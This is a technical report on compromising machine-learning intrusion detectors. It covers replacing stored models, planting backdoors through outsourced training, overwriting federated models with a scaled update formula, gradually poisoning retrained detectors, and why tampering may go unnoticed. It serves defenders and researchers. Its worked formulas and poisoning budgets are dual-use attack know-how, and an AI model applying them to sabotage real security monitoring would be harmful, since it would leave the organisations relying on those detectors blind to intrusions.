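An attacker who changes a detector's model can create a blind spot instead of searching for one. The difficulty depends mostly on the attacker's access. Changing the stored model or one of its updates requires write access to the defender's machine, or to the systems on which a vendor builds and delivers updates. A malicious supplier doesn't have to break in, because the customer installs the model willingly. When several organisations or devices train a model together, one participant may be able to overwrite it through the ordinary training process.

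### Changing a stored model or its update

A short search for this report found no experiment that replaced a deployed intrusion detector with a model trained on a small share of the data and measured the effect, though one may exist. The closest work found was *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the US. It tested how to prepare, but not how to install, replacements for models that classify nuclear reactor faults, using data from reactor simulators.

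Spirito and colleagues copied several classifiers with automated tools that try many types of model and keep the best one. For one target, the tool had only 625 data points labeled with the target's outputs, and the simpler attempts took at most five minutes each. They concluded that attackers could copy simple models of this kind almost perfectly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in a neural network that labels a reactor's condition as steady or transient, meaning that something has disturbed normal operation. They used the trained network's weights to design a trigger, a pattern added to 12 of the 97 features and meant to make the network give an answer the attacker chose. They then retrained only the last few layers on 200 samples, 100 unaltered and 100 with the trigger.

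At first the attack succeeded about 75% of the time when the chosen answer was "transient" and about 50% when it was "steady". After the researchers corrected how their program selected the part of the network to target, all 12 further trials for "transient" and all 6 for "steady" succeeded.

This was probably an easy test, because the researchers appear to have measured the network's normal accuracy on the same 100 unaltered samples they used for retraining. When they tried the method on a ten-class classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy on unaltered images fell considerably.

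Model replacement itself appears only in scenarios that Spirito and colleagues wrote to help defenders plan. The scenarios are fictional, so they are not evidence that a replacement would work. In one, an insider installs a classifier with a backdoor during scheduled maintenance. In another, a hacker uses a part-time employee's account to overwrite a safety model, and an engineer becomes suspicious because the new model is less accurate.

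### Why access costs more than data

An attacker who can overwrite a model file can usually read it too. The attacker can therefore build the replacement from a copy of the defender's own model.

An attacker who only wants to silence the detector may need no data. If the attacker replaced Kitsune's threshold with an enormous number, for example, the detector would never alert. However, an analyst who normally gets 109 alerts a day would probably notice if they stopped.

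To stay hidden, the attacker would need a replacement model that still raises the usual false alarms and detects familiar attacks, and suppresses only the alerts for the planned intrusion. Retraining the original model on a few hundred samples might be enough. This is this report's inference from the reactor experiment, and none of the studies discussed here confirms it on an intrusion detector.

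Getting access to the detector is harder. A 2023 review of realistic attacks on network detectors, also titled *SoK*, calls full access to a deployed detector highly unlikely because defenders isolate these systems. It adds that developers usually train detectors in secure environments on traffic they have checked. Defenders can also sign model files and verify what a machine is running. *TamperNN* (2019) proposes querying a deployed model for signs of tampering.

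An attacker may reach the model more easily through a vendor's updates or the retraining that keeps a detector current. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues propose a way to reduce the risk of someone planting a backdoor during retraining.

Limits on queries don't help against any of this, since the attacker doesn't need the detector's answers.

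### Backdoors in one-class sequence detectors

A customer who pays a provider to train a detector gives that provider complete control over the model. In *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) consider a customer who can't afford the necessary computing power and sends the training data to a malicious computing provider. The customer tests the finished model on private data that the provider can't see.

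The targets were two anomaly detectors that read sequences of log entries, Deep SVDD and OC4Seq. Deep SVDD uses a neural network f to turn each sequence x into a point f(x). Training moves the points for normal sequences towards a centre c by minimising the average of

‖f(x) − c‖²,

the squared distance from the centre. The detector later raises an alert if a sequence's distance from c exceeds a threshold. OC4Seq applies the same idea to whole sequences and to shorter stretches within them.

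The backdoor has to make the detector ignore certain positions in a sequence. Cheng and Yuan took 50 normal sequences of 40 entries each and made 200 variants of each by replacing six entries with other normal entries. Because the other 34 entries never changed, the model learned to rely on them and give little weight to the six that did. Those 34 entries became the trigger, and an attacker could later put abnormal entries in the six positions.

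The resulting 10,000 variants made up a tenth of the 100,000 training sequences. None contained anything abnormal, so a customer who inspected the data would find no attacks in it. The provider also changed the training objective, which someone who could only alter the data couldn't do. This change was meant to pull the variants towards the centre and keep them close to the sequences they came from.

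Cheng and Yuan tested the detectors on public logs from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird. The table shows the results on sequences without the trigger.

| Detector and logs | Recall, honest training | Recall, with backdoor | F1, honest training | F1, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, BlueGene/L | 94.4% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
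| OC4Seq, BlueGene/L | 94.0% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | 82.8% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 79.7% |

In three of the four cases, the compromised model had a higher F1 than the clean one, so a customer choosing between them might well have picked the one with the backdoor. In the fourth, recall was 12.2 percentage points lower, so the detector missed 61 more of the 500 abnormal test sequences. A customer would have trouble recognising even that as a warning, because the provider doesn't deliver a clean model for comparison.

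When a triggered sequence contained only one abnormal entry, models trained without the backdoor usually missed it too. They detected far more triggered sequences as the number of abnormal entries rose towards six, but Cheng and Yuan report that the compromised models still missed most of them. The backdoor is therefore most useful for intrusions that leave several abnormal entries close together.

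The attacker also has to reproduce one of the planted sequences around the intrusion. Cheng and Yuan did this by editing recorded logs. On a working machine, other programs would add log entries that could break up the 34-entry trigger, but the experiments did not test this.

### Backdoors in industrial attack detectors

A trigger is easier to produce when the attacker can falsify the data that reaches the detector. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on an autoencoder trained on BATADAL, the simulated water network from the concealment experiments described earlier. The attacker is either an insider who tampers with the training data or an outside company that trains the detector. The insider's attack is poisoning by this report's definitions, because the defender still trains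 the detector.

The trigger is a combination of pump and valve settings that never occurs in normal operation. The network has 12 such settings, each on or off, which gives 4,096 possible combinations, and 4,008 of them are missing from the training data. The attacker puts one of the missing combinations into otherwise normal training rows, and the autoencoder learns to reproduce it. During the real attack, the attacker reports the same combination to the detector, which is then more likely to treat the accompanying sensor readings as normal.

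Walita and colleagues altered or added rows equal to 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the 48,107 training rows. In the most effective version, they searched for a combination that the detector accepted especially easily. This lowered average recall across the dataset's 14 attacks from 0.58 to 0.19. Randomly chosen combinations lowered it only to between 0.45 and 0.48.

The detector's recall varied widely around the averages, falling to zero for two of the attacks but only from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83 for two others. An attacker who controlled the settings of a single controller gained little, leaving the detector with an average recall of 0.52.

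The figure of 0.19 is also close to a best case for the attacker, because Walita and colleagues chose the best result for each attack. When they repeated the training ten times with different random choices and tested the detectors on a separate set of attack samples, recall ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.999 for a clean detector. The backdoor was still very effective, but an attacker couldn't rely on reducing recall to 0.19.

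Without the trigger, the detectors' accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 93.6% to 91.8% at worst, which Walita and colleagues consider a small loss. But recall fell from 0.597 to 0.465 in the most effective version, so the detector missed about 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have detected. This hardly affected accuracy because most test rows are harmless. A buyer who compared the detector's recall with that of an honestly trained one might notice the drop.

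Preparing the backdoor took about 129 seconds on average. The attack then required no further computation, whereas one earlier concealment method needed more than two seconds per sample. The attacker also didn't need to know in advance what the sensor readings would look like, which an earlier poisoning method requires. A model poisoned to hide one attack also hid another in 26 of the 42 combinations that Walita and colleagues tested.

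### How little data a backdoor can need

Backdoors in classifiers may need far fewer altered examples. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that altering 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million, created effective backdoors in neural networks that classify network flows, without reducing their performance on clean data. The experiments used public datasets, including CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

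The gap between 0.001% and the 2% to 20% in the industrial experiments could come from the type of detector. A classifier learns from labels, so a few examples that pair a distinctive trigger with the label "harmless" can teach it a strong rule. An anomaly detector has no labels to falsify, so the attacker has to make a pattern common enough for the model to learn it as normal. This explanation is this report's own, and Cheng and Yuan's result can't confirm it because they altered 10% of their training data without looking for the smallest share that would work.

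An attacker can supply compromised data without supplying the model. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the examples of uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, imitating the site of a genuine dataset, and bribing a company that labels data. These routes all depend on a defender trusting outside data, so a detector that learns only from its own network's traffic would avoid them. According to the same paper, however, researchers consider backdoors hard to plant in intrusion detectors.

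### Overwriting a jointly trained model

Federated learning lets organisations train a detector together without sharing their network traffic, which can contain sensitive information. In *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) consider it well suited to intrusion detection because traffic is already spread across devices, routers and organisations.

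Training proceeds in rounds. A server sends the current shared model, G, to some or all of the participants. Participant i trains it on local data, which produces a new model, Lᵢ, and returns the change, Lᵢ − G. The server combines the changes into the next shared model:

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G).

Here n is the total number of participants, and the setting η controls how far the model moves in each round. Each model symbol stands for a list of weights, and the server applies the formula to every weight.

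In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues worked out what a malicious participant has to send to replace G with a chosen model, X. Let A be the model the attacker sends. Setting G′ equal to X and separating the attacker's change from the honest ones gives

X = G + (η/n) [(A − G) + Σ_honest (Lᵢ − G)].

Solving for A gives

A = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ_honest (Lᵢ − G).

The attacker can't see the honest changes. But if they nearly cancel each other out, their sum is close to zero, and the attacker can leave it out:

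A ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G).

The attacker enlarges the desired change by n/η, which offsets the shrinking that occurs when the server averages.

Suppose a model has a single weight and all ten participants take part in the round, so n = 10. If η = 1, G = 2 and X = 3, the attacker sends 2 + 10 × (3 − 2) = 12. If the nine honest participants all send 2, the average is (12 + 9 × 2)/10 = 3, the value the attacker wanted.

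If the honest participants all send 2.2 instead, their changes don't cancel, and the average is 3.18. A small overshoot may not matter, but large honest changes can erase a backdoor. Honest changes tend to be largest early in training, when participants are still learning the same basic patterns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early disappeared quickly, while those planted when the model had nearly converged lasted much longer.

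Researchers tested the attack on image recognition and on predicting the next word in posts from the website Reddit. In each round, the server chose 10 of 100 participants for the image task and 100 of about 83,000 for the word task. In both tasks, one malicious participant in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's normal accuracy. The success rate then declined gradually as honest participants continued training the model.

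Poisoning the local training data without scaling up the resulting model update failed in the same single-round test. In the image task, an attacker using only data poisoning had to control 20% of the participants to match model replacement with 1%.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt the earlier objection that the attack requires precise control over the averaging. Backdoors still worked well when the attacker enlarged the change by less than n/η, and enlarging it by more did not ruin the model's accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can estimate the right factor over several rounds.

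### Limits on updates and ways around them

The obvious defence is to cap the size of each participant's change. In the example, the attacker's change is 12 − 2 = 10. If the server caps changes at 1, it treats the attacker's model as 3, and the average moves only to 2.1. The attacker then has no more influence than an honest participant whose change reaches the cap.

For a model with many weights, the server measures the overall size of the change, ‖Lᵢ − G‖, and multiplies the change by

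min(1, S / ‖Lᵢ − G‖),

where S is the cap. Changes smaller than S stay as they are.

A cap works less well if the attacker controls several participants. If five of the ten send the largest permitted change, the average moves to 2.5. A cap also doesn't stop a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model. If the attacker's target is 2.1 instead of 3, the attacker needs to send only 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3, which the cap allows.

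Bagdasaryan and colleagues found both effects in the word-prediction task when they combined a cap with random noise. The attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Five of the ten backdoors they tried needed changes larger than the cap. Tighter caps and stronger noise could stop the attack, but they made the model much worse at its normal task.

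Taking the median instead of the mean would defeat the attack in the single-weight example, because the median of nine 2s and one 12 is 2. However, a median also discards unusual but honest contributions. Even with no attacker, a word predictor trained using the median reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% using the mean.

Another method, Krum, selects the submitted model that lies closest to its neighbours instead of averaging the submissions. Honest models vary a lot, so if an attacker submits several compromised models close to the current shared model, Krum is likely to pick one of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that Krum makes the attack easier, since the attacker no longer has to enlarge the model update.

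A server could also look for suspicious changes and reject them. An attacker who knows how the check works can respond by training the compromised model to pass it, minimising

α × (error on the normal and backdoor tasks) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks),

where α sets the balance between the two aims. Some federated systems rule out such checks altogether, because they use encryption that lets the server calculate the total without seeing any participant's contribution.

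Differences between participants' data affect both attacks and defenses. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) trained image and text classifiers on data that differed between participants to varying degrees. Backdoors were less successful and less predictable when the data differed more, but attackers could recover much of the lost effect by adding the altered examples at the end of local training. Checks that compare the direction of participants' model changes also became less reliable, because honest participants with unusual data looked similar to attackers.

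This may be a problem for intrusion detectors, since normal traffic differs from one network to another. However, the results are for images and text and date from 2018 to 2021, so they don't establish how well newer defences would work.

### Tests on jointly trained intrusion detectors

The search for this report found no test of the replacement formula on a federated intrusion detector. Liu and colleagues list poisoning and the shortage of realistic federated benchmarks among the field's open problems, and these two problems may partly explain the lack of tests.

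*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* describes a related experiment on data from real computers. Marchal, Karpuk and Kirichenko, then at the security company F-Secure, attacked an anomaly detector that monitors which programs start other programs. The detector flags pairs in which both programs are common but rarely occur together, such as Microsoft Word opening a command prompt, which is a strong sign of a malicious email attachment.

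Each client counts the pairs it observes and sends the counts to a server, which adds them up and returns a shared model. The model sorts pairs into numbered categories of suspicion. Category 1 contains the most ordinary 90% of events, and higher categories contain more suspicious ones. In 24 hours, 247 clients reported about 22.5 million program launches, an average of 91,007 each.

The attacker controlled one client and sent one false update. The simplest attack added launches of the pair that the attacker planned to use, so that the pair would look ordinary. This worked about half the time when the researchers added exactly the number of launches they had calculated, and every time when they added 20% more.

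Another attack left the planned pair unchanged and shifted the thresholds between categories by adding many other rare pairs, so a defender who looked for the planned pair in the update would find nothing. The table compares the number of launches added in several examples with an average client's daily total.

| Effect on the shared model | Launches added | Share of an average client's day |
|---|---|---|
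| Pair A moved to category 20 | 410 | 0.5% |
| Pair A moved to category 1 | 3,244 | 3.6% |
| Pair B moved to category 20 | 13,683 | 15% |
| Pair B moved to category 1 | 145,920 | 160% |
| Thresholds shifted, pair A from category 50 to 30 | 9,047 | 10% |
| Thresholds shifted, pair C from category 40 to 10 | 345,466 | 380% |

Even the largest number might not stand out if it came from a client that reports many launches. One client reported over 5.6 million, a quarter of the total.

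This attack works because the server doesn't limit what one client can contribute. Model replacement exploits a similar weakness, but this attack doesn't use the replacement formula. Marchal and colleagues recommend that clients send frequencies instead of counts, so that each client has the same weight. By this report's calculation, one client could then add at most the equivalent of about 91,000 launches, its equal share of the total. That would rule out the two largest attacks in the table but still allow the other four. Equal weights, like a cap on model changes, stop only attacks that need an unusually large contribution.

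The researchers also considered rejecting clients whose data differed from everyone else's, but this failed because honest clients already differed greatly from one another. Comparing each client with its own past was more promising and revealed some of the larger changes, but additions of a few hundred launches were still hard to detect.

Comparing participants should work better when all the devices do the same job. *CIoTA* (2018) describes a system in which smart devices jointly learn how an application normally behaves, and each device rejects a combined model that differs too much from its own. Its designers attacked one or more devices just after installation, when the system was most vulnerable. If the malicious code behaved differently from the application, the other devices rejected the altered model.

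When the malicious code closely resembled the application, no alert sounded and the altered model spread. The other devices could still detect the attack, because the system leaves out new behaviour unless enough devices have reported it. That protection depends on most devices being honest and having similar behaviour to report, and Marchal and colleagues' 247 clients wouldn't have met the second condition.

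## Why a compromised anomaly detector may give no warning

A replaced model can keep running for as long as nobody has a reason to inspect it. The most likely reason would be an odd change in the alerts, but an attacker who chooses the model also influences the alerts. The argument that a compromised detector may therefore stay silent is this report's own, though the studies below support parts of it. It has four premises:

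- Staff learn what the detector decided only from its alerts.
- Nobody labels the traffic that the detector passes as normal.
- Attacks are rare.
- The detector doesn't examine its own model.

Where all four hold, a day on which the detector misses an intrusion looks just like a day without one.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise describes common practice more than a technical limit. Kitsune computes a score for every packet, and a defender who stored those scores could notice a shift in them even if the number of alerts stayed the same. An attacker who expected this would have to match the old scores as well as the old alerts.

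The second premise is harder to avoid. In the hypothetical network, analysts review 109 alerts a day and have no labels for the other 99,891 flows. Suppose that each day a compromised detector raises 100 false alarms and flags none of the ten malicious flows, and an analyst inspects 100 unflagged flows at random. Even an analyst who recognised every attack on sight would find a malicious flow only about every 100 days.

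On the third premise, *Robustness of ML-Enhanced IDS to Stealthy Adversaries* (Wong and Emanuello, 2021) calls it widely accepted that malicious activity makes up less than 1% of the records in an enterprise network. The premise is weaker for a detector that faces the open internet, because scans and failed break-ins may trigger alerts all day, and analysts would probably notice if those alerts stopped.

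The fourth premise holds for most designs because an anomaly detector takes traffic or system activity as input, not its own weights. The old model might catch the break-in that leads to its replacement, but a tampered vendor update requires no break-in on the customer's network. Some checks don't depend on the detector's alerts. Separate software can check the model file, and the devices in CIoTA reject a shared model that differs too much from their own.

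### What the alert count would reveal

The table compares a normal day on the hypothetical network with three kinds of failure. The last row adds one malicious flow, the attacker's planned intrusion.

| Detector | False alarms | Real alerts | All alerts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 100 | 9 | 109 | 99.899% |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.990% |
| Replacement that misses every attack | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.890% |
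| Replacement that misses only the planned intrusion | 100 | 9 | 109 | 99.898% |

Analysts would notice within a day if a detector stopped producing alerts. The replacement that misses every attack is much harder to spot from the total, because alert counts vary by chance. If alerts arrive independently at a steady average of 109 a day, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of that mean, about 10.4. About two-thirds of normal days would then have between 99 and 119 alerts, so a day with 100 would look ordinary.

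Watching for longer helps, because the shortfall grows faster than the chance variation. After n days the replacement has raised about 9n fewer alerts than expected, while the standard deviation of the total is 10.4√n. The shortfall reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for raising an alarm, when

n = (3 × 10.4 / 9)² ≈ 12.1,

so the defender needs about 13 days.

That figure is close to a best case because it assumes that the defender knows the normal average exactly and that traffic is stable. Even then, the count on day 13 is only slightly more likely than not to cross the threshold, and reaching a 90% chance takes about 24 days. If the daily standard deviation were 20 instead of 10.4, the shortfall would take about 45 days to reach three standard deviations.

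Real traffic is unlikely to be so stable. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection* tests control charts, which flag values outside an expected range, on flow data from an internet provider's main network. Because traffic follows regular cycles and successive measurements are correlated, the method forecasts each value and charts the forecasting errors. A defender who charts alert counts would probably need a similar correction.

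The attacker can also remove the shortfall by giving the replacement a slightly higher false alarm rate. At 0.109% instead of 0.100%, it would raise about 109 false alarms a day, and counting alarms would not reveal a drop, however long the count continued.

Counting confirmed attacks works much better. Real alerts would fall from nine a day to none. If the daily number varies randomly around an average of nine, a day with none should happen by chance about once in 8,100 days. Analysts who reliably separate real alerts from false ones could therefore become suspicious on the first day, which gives the attacker a good reason not to use a model that misses every attack.

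### Why imitation makes a replacement hard to notice

A careful attacker would install a replacement that differs from the original detector only in its answers about the planned intrusion. This copy mainly needs to match the original on ordinary traffic, which should be the easiest part for a surrogate to imitate. In evasion, the attacker uses a copy to rehearse an intrusion, so it needs to match the original on malicious traffic.

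The earlier comparison of hypothetical copies included one that reproduced only the false alarms. That copy would be a poor guide for rehearsing an attack but a nearly ideal replacement in daily use, because it would change only nine answers in 100,000.

Matching the number of false alarms may not be enough, because analysts can get used to particular ones. If a nightly backup has triggered an alert at 2 a.m. for a year, someone might ask why it stopped. *Processing Intrusion Detection Alert Aggregates with Time Series Modeling* (Viinikka, Debar and colleagues, 2009) found that alerts caused by normal system behaviour can contain strong regularities, and modelled them on an operational network. A defender could use such a model to notice that a familiar alert had disappeared. Viinikka and colleagues instead wanted to filter out the regular alerts so that the operator wouldn't have to read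 them, and an operator who no longer sees an alert is unlikely to notice when it stops.

A replacement trained on the old model's answers would still raise the backup alert and the other alerts. If it also kept detecting familiar attacks, the total number of alerts and the number of confirmed attacks would not change.

### Teaching a detector the wrong normal

An attacker who can't write to the model may still be able to change what it learns. Many anomaly detectors retrain on recent traffic, most of which nobody checks by hand. The attacker can send slightly unusual traffic that raises no alert, gradually shifting what the detector classifies as normal until that includes an intrusion.

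Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much traffic this takes against a very simple anomaly detector. The detector treats each input as a point and uses the average of its training points, c, as the centre of normal behaviour. It raises an alert on an input x if

‖x − c‖ > r,

where the radius r is fixed. Every input that raises no alert joins the training data and moves the centre slightly. The attacker's best strategy is to place each input just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the intrusion. The centre then moves towards the intrusion without a single alert from the attacker's traffic.

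Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, and n the number of points used for the original training. If the detector remembers everything it has ever accepted, each new point matters less than the last, and the attacker needs at least

i = n(e^D − 1)

inputs. If the detector keeps only a fixed number n of points and discards old ones as new ones arrive, each input moves the centre by the same amount, and the attacker needs only i = nD. The table applies both formulas to a detector with 1,000 training points.

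| Distance moved | Inputs needed if the detector remembers everything | Inputs needed if it keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

A detector that never discards old training data is safer, but it adapts more and more slowly to real changes in the network, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point most similar to each new one, to keep the training data varied. In simulations with many features, this made the detector even easier for an attacker to shift.

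These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a working network, harmless traffic keeps pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the training data, the average push forward at each step is ν/n and the average pull back is (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν),

and the centre can't move further on average, however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the data can move it by only 0.053 radii, while one with half the data can move it by a full radius.

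In the hypothetical network, an attacker would have to shift the centre by half a radius to hide an intrusion that lies 1.5 radii from it. By this report's calculation, the attacker would need to supply a third of the training data, or 50,000 extra flows a day on top of the usual 100,000. An intrusion just outside the boundary would require far fewer extra flows.

The limit depends on harmless traffic staying in the training data. As the boundary moves, some harmless inputs fall outside it, raise false alarms and drop out of the training data, so the pull back weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap, α, on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the defender assumes an attack and restores a safe version of the model. The average shift can then be at most

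(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5% of the data and a cap of 1%, that comes to about 0.063 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 above. An attacker who pushed further would cause more false alarms and trigger the reset, so an increase in alerts can be a sign of an attack meant to suppress them.

Kloft and Laskov report that experiments confirmed the bounds, using ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attack samples from 20 real exploits. The bounds cover only this type of detector, and they depend on how the attacker's share of the traffic is defined. If a detector learns a separate model of normal traffic for each device, an intruder who controls one device might supply 90% of that device's traffic. The formula without the cap would then allow a shift of nine radii.

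### Gradual poisoning of autoencoders

Neural networks have no comparable formula, so the evidence comes from experiments. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested autoencoders on data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Their attacker has complete knowledge of the detector and falsifies one water-level sensor's readings to make a tank overflow or run dry. The detector retrains regularly, but only on readings that raised no alert.

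The simpler of their two methods moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack. If a step would raise an alert, the attacker tries a smaller one. The detector retrains after each successful step. In this experiment, an attack counts as hidden only if the retrained detector raises no alert on the attack and no false alarms on normal data.

The researchers tested four attacks at the default alert threshold of 0.2 and three at a stricter 0.1. In six of these seven cases, the method hid the attack whether the detector examined readings in sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30. In the seventh, at the 0.1 threshold, it hid the attack only with sequences of two. Hiding the same attack at the default threshold took only one or two poisoned samples at every sequence length.

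Longer sequences generally made poisoning harder. With sequences of length 2, the seven attacks needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a long stretch of false readings. With sequences of length 30, the six successful attacks needed between 5 and 39.

Lowering the threshold also made poisoning harder, and sometimes impossible. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset. On a noisier system, the defender might have much less room to lower it.

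An earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of ten SWaT attacks at full strength. They hid weakened versions of four, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those. Some of the false readings in these tests were far outside the normal range. In the later tests, the researchers simulated the attacks on normal data and changed a reading by no more than the width of that range. This difference may explain part of the reversal, and it suggests that gradual poisoning works best for attacks that already look fairly normal.

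### When the training data already contains attacks

A detector can also learn by accident to treat malicious activity as normal, if an intruder was active while the defender recorded the training data. Wong and Emanuello, of the US National Security Agency, say that nobody can record a completely clean baseline outside a controlled experiment. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that designers still usually assume the data is clean, even for smart devices, where training traffic often comes from routers already in use.

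Wong and Emanuello trained an autoencoder on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of synthetic network traffic, with exploits making up 0%, 0.75% or 1.5% of the training data. Detection of exploits got slightly worse as the share rose. Detection of another type of attack got worse at 0.75% but improved at 1.5%, probably by chance. They concluded that the detector was robust but called the findings preliminary, and each result came from a single training run.

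A larger comparison is less reassuring. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) trained 11 types of detector on SWaT data and added attack samples labelled as normal, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the training set. Adding noise to normal samples had little effect. For nine of the detectors, the table gives the F1 score after clean training and its largest fall in any test.

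| Detector | What it compares a reading with | F1, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | The density of nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | The angles between nearby training points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
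| KNN | The fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | A few main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | The usual spread of each feature | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a point | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Four of the five best detectors on clean data scored far lower when the added attacks equalled 1% of the training set. LOF fell to about 0.40, KNN to 0.34, ABOD to 0.31 and the LSTM autoencoder to 0.44. A defender who chose a detector by its score after clean training could easily have picked one of these.

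LOF, KNN and ABOD score a reading by comparing it with its neighbours, so one attack sample in the training data can make similar attacks look normal. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole training set, which a few attack samples hardly change. The researchers' data split may have exaggerated this difference, because a test reading and an added attack sample could come from almost the same moment of the same attack. An intruder would benefit less if the next attack looked different from the added samples.

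In another respect, the experiment favoured the defender, because Ozbek and colleagues set a new threshold for every contaminated detector using clean, labelled examples that included attacks. A defender with such examples could also use them to discover that the detector had stopped working.

One remedy is to clean the training data first. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on the suspect data, records how the similarity between each sample and its reconstruction changes early in training, and removes samples whose pattern of change is unusual. Across eight models and ten datasets, this raised F1 by an average of 11.2%, and the defender didn't need to know how much of the data was bad.

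The method relies on bad samples being sparse, so large amounts of similar traffic from an intruder might survive the cleaning. It can also remove samples of rare but harmless behaviour. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that such samples may carry useful information, and a detector trained without them could later raise false alarms about similar behaviour.

### Why accuracy can look healthy

A defender who keeps a set of labelled examples can test the detector after each update, but overall accuracy is a poor indicator of tampering. In the hypothetical network, a replacement detector that misses every attack lowers accuracy by only 0.009 percentage points.

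In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (August 2026), Ariffin, Haris and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier. They trained a detector on CICIDS2017 in four stages, each introducing new types of traffic. To stop the model forgetting earlier stages, they stored a small share of past examples and mixed them into later training. The simulated attacker could change the stored examples but not the model.

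In the first attack, the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any defender would notice. The test design probably made the drop larger, because harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage. The two types of traffic introduced last make up 0.52% of the test data, and a model trained with no stored examples also scored 0.52%. Corrupting the labels therefore did about as much damage as deleting the examples.

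The second attack planted a backdoor. The attacker changed the timing features of some stored examples and labelled them harmless, so that the model learned to pass attacks with the same timing. Accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%. In six of nine tests, an estimated 95% to 100% of these attacks got through. The other three estimates were between 150% and 220% and can't be used as success rates, because the calculation sometimes included more errors than the altered samples could have caused.

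Macro-F1, an average that gives every class equal weight, was a better warning. It fell from 0.996 to between 0.968 and 0.893, depending on how many examples the detector stored. Ariffin and colleagues think a defender could easily dismiss the drop as noise. A defender who knew the usual value might take a ten-point fall more seriously, but would still not know which attacks the detector now let through.

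Both measures also require labels. On live traffic, the defender has labels only for alerts that analysts have reviewed, not for attacks that the detector missed.

### Whether analysts or other sensors would notice

One objection is that no organisation relies on a single detector. Analysts know their network, and antivirus software, server logs and other detectors cover the same machines. The confirmed-attack calculation supports this objection, since analysts who normally confirm nine attacks a day would soon notice if they stopped finding any.

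That depends on analysts having the time to investigate alerts properly. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, then studied the views of 21 in more depth. The practitioners confirmed that their tools had high false positive rates. Most of these alerts were benign triggers, meaning correct alerts about behaviour with a legitimate explanation, which analysts may choose to ignore. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research in which alerts that weren't specific enough caused analysts a lot of unnecessary work. Analysts who already dismiss most alerts may not notice when one is missing.

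Confirmed attacks may also be much rarer than nine a day. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, separate successful attacks from attempts when they measure alerts at a working operations centre. If analysts confirm an average of one successful attack a month, three months without any would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Seeded tests, in which the defender sends harmless imitations of attacks, would shorten the wait.

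Some centres watch their alert counts. *Performance metrics, part 2*, the security company Expel's account of its own methods, describes a statistical test for changes in the average number of alerts per day. Expel uses it largely to check that analysts can handle the workload. The same test should reveal a detector that has stopped producing alerts and might reveal a lasting drop from 109 to 100, but it wouldn't detect a replacement that kept the average at 109.

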